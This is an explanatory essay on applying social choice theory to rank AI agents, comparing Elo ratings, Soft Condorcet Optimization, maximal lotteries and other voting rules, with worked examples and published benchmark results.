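# Manfred Diaz's case for evaluating AI agents with social choice theory

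## What Diaz and his co-authors claim

Researchers compare AI systems by giving them tasks and ranking the results. An agent here is any system under evaluation, whether a language model, a game-playing program or a human player. Each task yields its own ranking of the agents, and the rankings usually disagree. Researchers usually combine them into a single ranking using average scores or Elo ratings, which are fitted so that the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Manfred Diaz, Marc Lanctot, Kate Larson and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat this step as an election. They propose applying the rules and theorems of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective ranking or choice.

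### Who wrote what

Diaz took his first degree in Havana and worked for nearly ten years as a software engineer and architect. In May 2025 he defended a PhD thesis, *Machine Learning Through The Science of The Artificial*, at the University of Montreal and Mila, a Montreal institute for AI research. Diaz writes on his website that AI has roots in "economics, game theory, mechanism design, and social choice theory", and that foundational problems in machine learning mirror problems in those fields. In a February 2025 post, he called the relationship "profound, historical, and foundational".

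Diaz's main contribution to evaluation is *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), on which he is the sixth of ten authors. Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) finds ratings that contradict as few of the comparisons in the data as possible. He reports that the paper won a best paper award at AAMAS 2025, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. He also helped prepare a tutorial on evaluating general AI agents, which Lanctot, Larson and Ian Gemp presented at the same conference. He and Aurélien Bück-Kaeffer wrote PopRank (2023), a software library of rating methods. People kept asking the SCO team how their method differed from Elo, and Diaz worked out an answer in *A Propos of Soft Condorcet Optimization and The Elo Rating System*, a set of notes that he calls "very much work in progress".

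Lanctot, Larson and colleagues made the broad case for voting rules before the SCO paper, in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which calls the approach Voting-as-Evaluation (VasE). Diaz is not among the paper's nine authors, who thank him for "continued discussions on evaluation methodologies", and his *Publications* lists the SCO paper but not this one. He is also not among the four authors of a later paper from the same circle, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Gemp and colleagues, 2026), which studies which task and which agents to sample next when each test costs money. Diaz's own work starts from the general argument in the 2023 paper.

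### The argument

Four premises carry the argument:

1. Judging a general agent means combining results from many tasks.
2. Scores from different tasks are often not comparable, but each task does put the agents in an order.
3. Combining orders is what voting rules do, and theorists have proved which properties each rule has.
4. An evaluator should therefore choose a rule by the properties he or she wants.

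Lanctot and colleagues define a general agent as any agent, human or learned, that can perform multiple tasks. The method of combining results across tasks matters because agents' rankings can differ a great deal from one task to another. In published results for eight learning programs on 54 Atari video games, no two games produced the same ranking, although most of the programs were variants of a single algorithm. Only someone who wants an overall verdict needs to combine results, though. A hospital choosing a model to summarise X-ray reports can look at the results for that task and ignore the rest.

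The case against averaging rests on units. Suppose two agents, X and Y, take three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Mean after dividing task 3 by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 200 | 116.7 | 50.7 |
| Y | 75 | 65 | 400 | 180 | 48 |

Y leads on the plain mean. If the third task is recorded in hundreds of points, X leads instead, though neither agent has changed. X wins two of the three tasks in either unit.

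Real benchmarks have this problem too. In the Atari game Skiing, every program scores below −10,000, far outside the range of scores in the other games. Nash averaging, a method from game theory, weights each task by solving a game between the agents and the tasks. Lanctot and colleagues point out that, on raw scores, it would put all the weight on Skiing.

The usual fix is to rescale the scores before combining them. This removes the dependence on units, but the evaluator still has to choose a scale, and that choice can decide the winner. AgentBench, a 2023 test of language models on eight tasks, weights each task by the reciprocal of its mean score. Applied to X and Y, that weighting puts Y ahead by 1.09 to 0.91. Another common method rescales each task so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, which puts X ahead by 0.67 to 0.33. If a third agent that scores zero on every task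 is added, the same 0-to-1 method puts Y ahead of X by 0.96 to 0.83, because the new agent lowers the bottom of each scale. In all of these cases, X outranks Y on two tasks and Y outranks X on one.

To get that stability, the count ignores how large the differences are, including that Y doubled X's score on the third task. Lanctot and colleagues concede that the sizes they discard "may contain useful signals". An order is also only as reliable as the scores it is based on, and a lead of 80 to 75 might reverse on a second run. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* starts from the problem that accurate comparison takes many samples, because results can be noisy and tasks correlated. The premise about units is strongest when tests use different units, such as seconds and points, and much weaker when every task measures the same quantity, such as money earned.

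### Five votes and a winner

To show what an election among agents looks like, Lanctot and colleagues invent a pentathlon. Agents A, B and C compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Cycling has a clock, basketball has baskets, and swimming has judges who mark technical merit and artistic expression. Nobody would average these numbers, but each event still produces a first, a second and a third place. Such a ranking is a vote: an ordering of some or all of the agents that comes from a task or from the outcome of a game. The five votes are:

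- A over B over C
- A over C over B
- C over A over B
- C over A over B
- B over C over A

An evaluator can compute pairwise counts from the votes. N(x, y) is the number of votes that place x above y, and the margin δ(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x) is x's lead over y. Each cell below gives the number of events in which the row agent finished above the column agent.

| | above A | above B | above C |
|---|---|---|---|
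| A | – | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – |

C finishes above A in three of the five events and above B in three of the five. That makes C the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every other agent in a majority of the votes comparing the two. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority decisions in 1785.

C's victory is easy to miss because A and C each come first twice and have the same pairwise record. In the matrices in Diaz's notes, each has six wins and four losses, while B has three wins and seven losses. A won four of its six against B, the weakest of the three, while C won three against each rival. A method that adds up wins and losses without regard to the opponent gives A and C the same score, which is why their Elo ratings are equal.

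The winner of the pentathlon therefore depends on the voting rule. One evaluator may require that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, come first, in which case C wins. Another may require that an agent that wins in two separate groups of tasks also win when the groups are combined. Plurality, which counts first places, meets this second requirement, as does the Borda count, which gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it in each vote. Both rules produce a tie between A and C. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic voting rule meets both requirements.

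Some sets of votes have no Condorcet winner. One example has three votes: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Rules that produce the same winner whenever a Condorcet winner exists can produce different winners here, so an evaluator needs some further reason to prefer one rule.

Lanctot and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of rule to the evaluator, since readers can then see from the choice which properties the evaluator values. They favour the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over agents that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The SCO paper, which Diaz co-wrote, instead targets the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. The AAMAS tutorial made a milder claim than either paper. Gemp repeated the tutorial at a symposium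 in Bath in September 2025, and the abstract on the University of Bath's *Tutorial Speaker* page lists social choice as one approach beside statistics, probabilistic choice models and game theory, each with its pros and cons.

Choosing a voting rule for its properties works only if the version in use has them. A theorem about a voting rule covers only that exact rule, and engineers often run a smoothed or approximate version because it is faster. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) treats the properties of maximal lotteries as practical guarantees for evaluators, for instance that adding copies of one agent does not change the probabilities of unrelated agents. It adds that these guarantees do not hold for every regulariser, the smoothing term in the optimisation. SCO is also an approximation, so it needed a separate proof that a Condorcet winner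 gets the highest rating.

The analogy with elections is looser for the voters. Citizens get one vote each because they have an equal claim to a say, but this reason doesn't apply to tasks such as archery and tennis. Whoever assembles the benchmark decides which tasks vote, and if that person includes two nearly identical coding tests, coding gets two votes. The inventors of Nash averaging, David Balduzzi and three colleagues, argued in 2018 that duplicating a task should not change the result. Lanctot and colleagues reject this requirement because it would prevent evaluators from giving important tasks more weight. Both positions are reasonable, but the second requires a good deal of trust in the person who picks the tasks, since no voting rule can correct for a lopsided selection that the evaluator has not noticed.

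### Tasks as voters, games as voters

The pentathlon belongs to what the VasE paper calls the agent-versus-task setting. Each task is a voter whose vote normally ranks all the agents, so 54 Atari games give 54 complete votes. Mark Rofin, Vladislav Mikhailov and colleagues had made a similar proposal, Vote'n'Rank, in October 2022, fourteen months before VasE. It ranks systems on multi-task benchmarks with voting rules instead of the mean score.

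In the agent-versus-agent setting, each game is treated as a voter, and its vote is the order in which the agents that played finished. Lanctot and colleagues use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territories called supply centres. Their data cover 31,049 games among 52,958 people. Each game ranks its seven players by the number of centres they hold at the end, which gives 21 pairwise comparisons.

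Votes of this kind leave most of the table of pairwise counts empty. The games contain about 652,000 comparisons, but the 52,958 players form about 1.4 billion possible pairs, so fewer than one pair in two thousand ever met. A Condorcet winner would have had to play at least 8,827 games to face every other player, six at a time. The concept settles the pentathlon but has almost no direct use here, and a ranking method has to infer how two players who never met compare from the opponents they share.

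A pentathlon ranking sums up past performances, but Lanctot and colleagues think a ranking of players should also predict the next game. The SCO paper treats each vote as a noisy sample of one true ranking, which the method tries to recover. That interpretation is natural for Diplomacy, where a strong player sometimes plays badly. It is harder to accept for archery and synchronised swimming, which require different skills and may have no single true order behind them. Chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed his ratings, is the smallest case of agents playing each other, since each vote compares just two players.

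## Where Elo ratings and voting rules disagree

### How Elo turns wins into ratings

Arpad Elo's system gives each agent i a rating r(i) and predicts how often i will beat another agent j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

Under Elo, two agents with equal ratings have the same chance of winning, and an agent rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to win ten games for every loss. After a game, the winner gains K(1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same number, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is a constant, often 32. With K = 32, an agent gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower.

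An evaluator who already has all the results can skip Elo's game-by-game updates and look for the ratings that make those results most probable. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (SCO; Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025), which Diaz co-wrote, describes Elo as a case of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The best-fitting ratings predict as many wins for each agent as it actually has, because if an agent had won more than its rating predicted, a higher rating would fit better.

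If every pair of agents meets equally often, Elo ranks the agents by total wins. When X has a higher rating than Y, the formula gives X a better chance than Y against every third agent, and a better than even chance against Y itself, so X's predicted wins exceed Y's. Predicted and actual wins are equal, so X also has more actual wins. When every vote ranks every agent, an agent gets one win and one Borda point for each agent ranked below it in each vote. Elo and the Borda count then produce the same ranking.

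Elo ratings and voting rules can disagree when some pairs of agents meet more often than others. Unlike a plain count of points, Elo accounts for opponents' strength, and this helps explain why it performs well in some tests.

### A near-copy changes the winner

The SCO paper gives a five-vote example of what can go wrong. Two votes rank A over B over C, and three rank C over A over B.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
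|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

C beats each rival by 3 votes to 2, so C is the Condorcet winner, and SCO ranks it first. Elo ranks A first because A has 7 of the 15 wins and C has 6. The fitted Elo ratings place A about 53 points above C, which gives A a 58% chance of beating C, although A did so in only two of the five votes.

A and B are clones, agents so similar that they are ranked next to each other in every vote. A beats B five times, while C beats B only three times. Without B, Elo puts C first by about 70 points, because three votes rank C over A and two rank A over C. A developer could have put A first by entering a slightly worse version of it.

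Cloning an agent can also make Elo's predictions less accurate without changing the ranking. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues' VasE paper, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three agents predict that A beats C only 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, that prediction drops to 63% because close contests with the copies dominate the fit.

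Someone who wants an agent that never does badly might reasonably choose A in the five-vote example, because A is never last, while C is last in two votes. A's average place is also better, at 1.6 against C's 1.8. But A avoids last place only because B finishes below it in every vote. Those five wins are real evidence of A's quality if B is an independent competitor, but they are weak evidence that A is better than C if B is last month's version of A.

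### Three properties and their conflicts

Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules mainly by three properties:

- **Condorcet consistency:** if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule chooses it.
- **Clone consistency:** removing one of a set of clones doesn't change whether the winner comes from that set, or which agent outside the set wins.
- **Population consistency:** if two separate groups of votes have a winner in common, the combined votes elect only the winners that the groups share.

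Their table covers nine rules:

| Rule | How it works | Condorcet | Clone | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One point for each place in the top k | no | no | yes |
| Borda | One point for each agent ranked below | no | no | yes |
| Plurality | One point for each first place | no | no | yes |
| Single transferable vote | Eliminates weak agents and transfers their votes | no | no | no |
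| Copeland | Counts rivals beaten, with half a point for a tie | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would close a cycle | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny-Young | Picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the votes | yes | no | no |
| Schulze | Compares chains of majority wins by their weakest link | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lottery | Picks a probability distribution over agents | yes | yes | yes |

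The table may underrate the single transferable vote, since theorists usually consider its single-winner form clone-consistent. The version in the VasE paper can elect several winners. Elo is not in the table, but the five-vote example shows that it lacks the first two properties.

Only the maximal lottery has all three properties, and it is also the only rule here that assigns probabilities of winning instead of naming a winner. An example with nine votes shows why a deterministic rule for choosing winners cannot be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent.

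In the first six votes, two rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Each agent beats one rival and loses to the other, always by 4 to 2. The rule must choose one of them, and we can assume it chooses A, because the same argument works for B or C with the names changed. The next three votes are two for A over C over B and one for C over A over B. A beats both rivals in these three, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose A again. Population consistency then requires A to win when the nine votes are combined. But C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 in the combined votes, so Condorcet consistency requires C to win.

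This could happen in a benchmark if the six votes came from language tasks and the three from coding tasks. A would be the best agent at both language and coding, but C would be the best overall. The conflict applies to choosing winners. Kemeny-Young, which SCO approximates, returns whole rankings, and if two groups of votes produce the same single ranking, the combined votes produce it too.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 is about rankings too, and it does not mention population consistency. It says that with three or more agents, no rule can turn every possible set of votes into a ranking while meeting three conditions:

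- If every vote puts X above Y, so does the result.
- No single voter dictates the result.
- The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how the votes order X and Y.

Elo and Borda break the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the five-vote example, where removing B reverses the order of A and C. Deciding each pair by majority meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. A Condorcet-consistent rule that ranks a three-way cycle must put some agent above another that beats it, and those two swap places if the third agent leaves. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to every rule in the table that returns a ranking, but the rules break independence in different cases. A Condorcet-consistent rule keeps a Condorcet winner first when any rival leaves, whereas under Borda or Elo a Condorcet winner can lose first place when a weak agent enters.

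### Choosing by lottery

A small example shows how to find a maximal lottery, the one that no other lottery beats. The example has two votes for A over B over C, two for C over A over B, and one for B over C over A. A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1, so no agent beats both of its rivals.

Let a, b and c be the probabilities the lottery gives to A, B and C. The lottery must at least break even against each agent, and it will then break even against any mixture of them:

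- against A: c − 3b ≥ 0
- against B: 3a − c ≥ 0
- against C: b − a ≥ 0

Together these give c ≥ 3b ≥ 3a ≥ c, so c = 3b = 3a. The probabilities add up to 1, so they are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. C gets the highest probability because a lottery that puts much weight on B loses heavily to A, and only C beats A.

Elo puts A first here, with 6 wins to C's 5 and B's 4. That choice is harder to fault than the one in the earlier example, because here there is no Condorcet winner to miss. A and C each lose once, by a single vote, and A's win is much bigger than C's. Kemeny-Young gives a tie between the rankings A > B > C and C > A > B. An evaluator who prefers the lottery's answer is making a trade-off here to get the lottery's properties on other sets of votes, such as independence of clones.

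The lottery satisfies population consistency because the margins from two groups of votes add up when the groups are combined. A lottery that is unbeaten in both groups is therefore unbeaten in the combined votes. In the nine-vote example, the first six votes give each agent a probability of one third, and the next three give A a probability of 1. The groups no longer have the same winner, so population consistency does not restrict the combined result.

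It is less obvious how an evaluator should use C's probability of 0.6, since it is not the probability that C is the best agent and evaluators don't want a random ranking. Lanctot and colleagues turn lotteries into a ranking by computing them repeatedly. The evaluator puts every agent with a positive probability on the top level, removes those agents, and computes a new lottery for the rest, repeating this until none remain. Agents on the same level are tied or part of a cycle, and their probabilities determine their order within that level.

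Nash averaging is based on a game in which one player picks agents and the other picks tasks, with scores as the payoffs. Lanctot and colleagues reject it partly because it needs comparable scores and leaves out most of the tasks. After they rescaled the scores for each Atari game, Nash averaging used only 4 of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first. When they added a human player and an agent that moved at random, it again used four games, only one of which was among the original four. On AgentBench, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the one task on which GPT-4 did not come first. This happens because the task player looks for the tasks that make the leading agents look worst. That might suit someone concerned about the worst case, but it is a strange way to summarize performance on 54 games.

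### Whether tasks are like voters

All of these properties take the votes as given, but a benchmark's designers choose the tasks that serve as voters, and that choice can decide the winner. In the five-vote example, suppose a designer replaces one of the two tasks that favour A with three near-identical versions. There are now four votes for A over B over C and three for C over A over B, which makes A the Condorcet winner. Clone consistency doesn't prevent this, because it covers copies of agents, not tasks.

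Some of the conditions also lose their moral force because tasks, unlike citizens, have no right to a say. A hospital might reasonably rank AI systems solely by a test of whether they miss emergencies, even though this would violate Arrow's condition against dictators.

Giving each task an equal vote therefore needs its own justification. One good justification would be that the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. If C then beats A on most of them, C will probably do better on the next task too. A benchmark assembled from whatever tests were available lacks this justification.

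Lanctot and colleagues reply that under VasE the task weights are "user-controlled rather than system-controlled". An evaluator who thinks coding matters twice as much as trivia can count each coding vote twice and disclose the weighting. This is an advantage over Nash averaging and raw averages, where a task can gain influence without anyone deciding that it should. User control doesn't establish which weights are right, and two evaluators who disclose different weights may correctly name different winners. Averages and Elo ratings also depend on the choice of tasks, so the objection is no reason to go back to them, but a result such as "most tasks prefer C" is only as authoritative as the list of tasks behind it.

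### Varied tasks and unstable rankings

A designer can avoid near-duplicates by choosing tasks that differ, but diversity trades off against the stability of the final ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024) also treat tasks as voters and models as candidates in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measure diversity by how much the tasks' rankings of the models differ, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for rankings that look random. They measure instability by how far the final ranking can move after changes that should not matter.

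For benchmarks that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the list or more. For benchmarks that average scores, they added random labels to some tasks, which shrinks the differences between models on those tasks without changing which model should rank first. Diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96 across seven of these benchmarks. The correlation was 0.61 for the win-rate benchmarks, but missing scores may have made this measurement less accurate.

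These results are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging change. Ranking by win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, so the tests on added models cover a kind of rule already known to be sensitive to weak entrants. Zhang and Hardt did not test any Condorcet-consistent rule, so their results support narrower conclusions about voting than their paper's title suggests.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, supply part of the missing test. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible set of votes, and they ask whether real benchmarks produce the sets that cause problems. They treat metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters, and study language models' results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They set out three conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that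 each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of such metrics, majority comparisons always form a ranking and meet Arrow's other conditions.

Majority comparisons formed a ranking in 93.65% of the cases that Gordienko and colleagues examined, compared with 66.64% for random votes. The figure depends heavily on which metrics are used as votes. It was 100% with three measures of accuracy, and 80.84% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Most of the comparisons involved only a handful of models. When the researchers searched all the models for cycles, they found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

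Borda rankings were fragile on the same data. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, the added model was Llama 2, the least accurate of the sixteen. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down one place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Claude fell from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

The trade-off that Zhang and Hardt describe still exists, but in a milder form. Voters give a stable ranking when they measure nearly the same thing, but sometimes give none when they measure different things. Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a ranking if the majority comparisons form one. Otherwise, they suggest reporting the Condorcet winner or, if there isn't one, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning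 problems, 40 produced a ranking, another 21 had only a Condorcet winner, and the remaining 19 had neither.

### Copies that never reach the count

Companies can also benefit from near-copies that the public never sees. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. It first used Elo ratings and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates ratings of the same kind from all the votes at once. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that in early 2025 Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

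To see how much this helped, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The gap is within the margin of error, so a company that publishes the higher score is benefiting from chance. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, but readers don't have to trust them to accept the basic effect, because the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than any one of them.

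Clone consistency cannot fix this, because it only limits the influence of copies that are still candidates when the votes are counted. Here the weaker copies have already been withdrawn, and the votes for the remaining copy happen to be unusually favorable. Ranked pairs or a maximal lottery would count those same votes. The fix has to come from the rules of entry. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, forbid withdrawals and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three.

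## Soft Condorcet Optimization and how voting methods did in tests

### From counting disagreements to fitting ratings

The Kendall-tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of agents that they put in opposite order. The Kemeny-Young rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the votes. In the five-vote example where Elo put A first, the rule picks C over A over B, which differs from the votes on 4 of the 15 comparisons. A over C over B differs on 5, A over B over C on 6, and the other three possible rankings on at least 9.

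This rule also has a statistical justification if votes are noisy copies of one true ranking. In the Mallows model, a vote's probability falls exponentially with its Kendall-tau distance from the true ranking. Diaz explains in his notes that, under this model, the ranking that makes the votes most probable is the one with the smallest total Kendall-tau distance to them.

The rule is hard to compute. Sixteen agents can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Good algorithms avoid checking every order, but the work still grows so fast that Lanctot and colleagues, in their 2026 study of active evaluation, call the rule impractical for more than 20 agents. The Diplomacy data, by comparison, have 52,958 players.

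SCO searches over ratings instead of orders. Each agent a gets a number θ(a), and sorting the numbers gives the ranking. When a vote places a above b, Kemeny-Young charges a ranking 1 if it has b above a, and 0 otherwise. SCO replaces that jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve:

charge = σ((θ(b) − θ(a)) / τ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The charge is one half when the ratings are equal, close to 0 when a is far ahead, and close to 1 when b is far ahead. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how large a gap counts as "far". The loss L(θ) is the sum of these charges over every pair in every vote. In the five-vote example, L is 7.5 when all the ratings are equal. It falls towards 4, the Kemeny-Young total, as the ratings spread out in the order C, A, B.

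Because the curve is smooth, a computer can minimise the loss by gradient descent. It calculates how the loss would change if each rating rose slightly, moves every rating a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each comparison raises the rating of the agent that finished higher and lowers the other's by the same amount. The computer can also process votes one at a time, so SCO can update its ratings after each game, as Elo does.

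### The difference from Elo

The difference comes down to one factor, which Diaz isolates in his notes. Set τ to 1 and let p = σ(θ(a) − θ(b)), which Elo would read as a's chance of beating b. When a finishes above b, SCO's charge is 1 − p and Elo's is −log p. The resulting steps are proportional to p(1 − p) for SCO and to 1 − p for Elo. Diaz calls the extra p a "damping coefficient". Its effect is largest when the result is an upset:

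| Winner's rating before the game | Elo step | SCO step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units above the loser's | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 units below the loser's | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Upsets change Elo ratings more than other results do, but they barely change SCO ratings. This follows from the Kemeny-Young rule, which adds a penalty of 1 for each comparison a ranking contradicts, however far apart the two agents are.

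The five-vote example shows how the damping changes the winner. If all ratings start equal, every comparison has the same weight, so SCO's first step depends only on each agent's wins minus its losses: +4 for A, +2 for C and −6 for B. A takes the lead, as it does under Elo. As B's rating falls, comparisons with B lose weight, and A's five wins over B soon add very little. The comparison between A and C then matters most, and C overtakes A because it wins that comparison 3 to 2. Under Elo, B's two wins over C count as upsets and keep pulling C's rating down.

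Diaz also doubts Elo's fitting procedure because the matrix of comparisons behind it is singular, so the data do not determine a unique set of ratings. This objection is weaker because raising every rating by the same amount changes no prediction, and an evaluator can remove the ambiguity by setting one rating to a constant. SCO's loss also depends only on differences between ratings, so it has the same ambiguity.

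### The guarantee for Condorcet winners

The SCO paper's Theorem 1 states that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, has the maximum rating at the global minimum of the loss. The ratings must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1,000. A short argument shows why. For agents c and b, the charges from all the votes add up to

N(b, c) + δ(c, b) · σ((θ(b) − θ(c)) / τ)

where N(b, c) is the number of votes for b over c and δ(c, b) is c's lead over b. If c is a Condorcet winner, δ(c, b) is positive for every b. Raising c's rating then lowers every term that involves c and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Any set of ratings that has c below the upper limit can therefore be improved, so at the minimum c is at the limit and no agent is above it.

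However, other agents may also be at the limit, since an agent that loses narrowly to c but beats many others heavily can tie with c. The theorem also describes the minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach. The loss is not convex, so it can have several local minima, and it is almost flat where ratings are far apart. Gradient descent always raises a Condorcet winner's rating, but the steps can become so small that the run ends before the winner reaches the top. The SCO paper also offers a branch-and-bound method, which searches for the global minimum by ruling out regions that cannot contain it.

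The paper's other alternative is a Fenchel-Young loss, which is convex and so has no separate local minima. The method repeatedly adds random noise to the ratings and sorts the agents, adjusting the ratings until the noisy rankings match the votes on average. When every vote ranks all the agents, this orders them by their average place, as the Borda count does. It can therefore miss the Condorcet winner, as in the five-vote example, where A has the better average place.

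SCO inherits no protection against clones from Kemeny-Young, which is not clone-consistent. Copies of a losing agent cannot displace a Condorcet winner at the minimum of SCO's loss, because the winner also beats the copies. But when the votes form a cycle, copies can change which agent comes first.

Diaz shows that wherever SCO's loss is flat, each agent's leads over its rivals, weighted by p(1 − p), add up to zero. A Condorcet winner's leads are all positive, so they cannot add up to zero, which restates the theorem. When there is no Condorcet winner, the meaning of the flat point is less clear. Diaz asks in a note to himself why it would be better than Elo's, and he suspects a connection with maximal lotteries.

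### Elections, tournaments and Diplomacy

The SCO team first measured how closely the method approximates Kemeny-Young, using votes from PrefLib, a public library of elections and other rankings. With up to ten candidates, the average distance from the Kemeny ranking was at most 0.043, on a scale where 1 means every pair is reversed. For ten candidates, that is about two of the 45 pairs. In cases with more than 500 candidates and a Condorcet winner, SCO ranked the winner first only 56% of the time, probably because descent stopped short of the minimum. SCO is therefore least dependable on the large problems for which Kemeny-Young is too slow.

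The team also simulated noisy tournaments with a known true ranking and some pairings left out. Of the methods compared, SCO's ranking was closest to the true one when at least 59% of the pairings were missing, but it did not have this lead when fewer were missing.

Diplomacy is an extreme case of missing pairings. The test was to rank the players from some games and then predict the order of finish in games held back. On average, guessing would put half of a game's 21 pairs of players in the wrong order.

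| Method | Pairs wrong per game | Share of pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.5 | 50% |
| Elo | 8.34 | 39.7% |
| SCO | 8.10 | 38.6% |
| SCO with the Fenchel-Young loss | 8.05 | 38.3% |

SCO gets about one more pair right than Elo every four games. Even that may slightly overstate its advantage, because these figures are the lowest points of the test curves. An evaluator who cannot see the test results would not know exactly when to stop the descent.

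The earlier VasE paper had also tested voting rules on these games, using 50 random splits, each with 28,049 games for ranking the players and 3,000 for testing. Copeland did best. Both Copeland and approval voting for the top two or top three places did significantly better than Elo, while Borda did significantly worse.

Voting rules can therefore predict Diplomacy results better than Elo, but these tests don't show that Condorcet consistency is the reason. Approval voting lacks that property but still beat Elo, and the Fenchel-Young version of SCO did slightly better than the version with the guarantee. The VasE paper suggests that Copeland did well because its scores don't also have to predict the probability of each win.

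On Atari, the choice of voting rule made little difference. All nine rules in the VasE paper ranked the program Rainbow first, and so did Elo. Only one of the eight programs, A3C, changed its position relative to the others, and it was also the only program of its type. Plurality ranked A3C second because it came first in many games, while rules that consider each game's full ranking placed it lower.

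The results for language models were similar at the top. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner on AgentBench and came first under every voting rule and in the benchmark's own scoring. Further down, the repeated maximal lottery put two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001, on different levels, although their overall AgentBench scores differed by only 0.07. Once the stronger models were removed, text-davinci-002 beat each remaining model on a majority of tasks. Neither test had a true ranking to compare with, so the tests show how the rules behave but not which is more accurate.

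### Learning a ranking from few tests

All of these methods assume the votes have already been collected. A full run of a large language-model benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so an evaluator may need a good ranking before testing is complete. In the active-evaluation study, Lanctot and colleagues compared how quickly methods reach a good ranking. In each of 10,000 rounds, an algorithm picked a task and two agents, received one noisy score for each agent, and reported a new ranking. Elo, SCO and most of the other methods picked tasks and agents at random.

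The main error measure focuses on the best agents. With eight agents and a target of the top three, the share of the true top three missing from the method's own top three has a weight of five sevenths. The other two sevenths of the error depends on how many pairs within the true top three the method puts in the wrong order. Averaging this error over all rounds rewards methods that learn early.

For the synthetic tests, the researchers drew a true ranking of eight agents and generated 50 task rankings from the Mallows model. Each agent's average score on a task was between 0 and 100, and single scores varied around it with a standard deviation of 20. In one setting most tasks were close to the true ranking, and in another they varied more. The researchers also ran a version with eight added clones, and a simulation based on published scores for eight agents on 57 Atari games. Lower numbers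 are better:

| Method | Similar tasks | Varied tasks | Clones added | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| SCO | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.043 |

Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is "a consistently reliable choice" in practice despite its known theoretical faults. On synthetic data, Elo did slightly better than SCO and clearly better than the maximal lottery, the rule the VasE paper had favoured.

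The design of the synthetic test helps explain this. Random sampling makes all pairs of agents meet about equally often, so Elo ranks them by total wins. In the Mallows model, better agents win more comparisons on average, so ranking by total wins leads to the true ranking. The weaknesses shown in the five-vote example are therefore unlikely to appear. Simple averaging did even better on similar tasks because every synthetic task used the same 0-to-100 scale, which removes the main objection to averaging.

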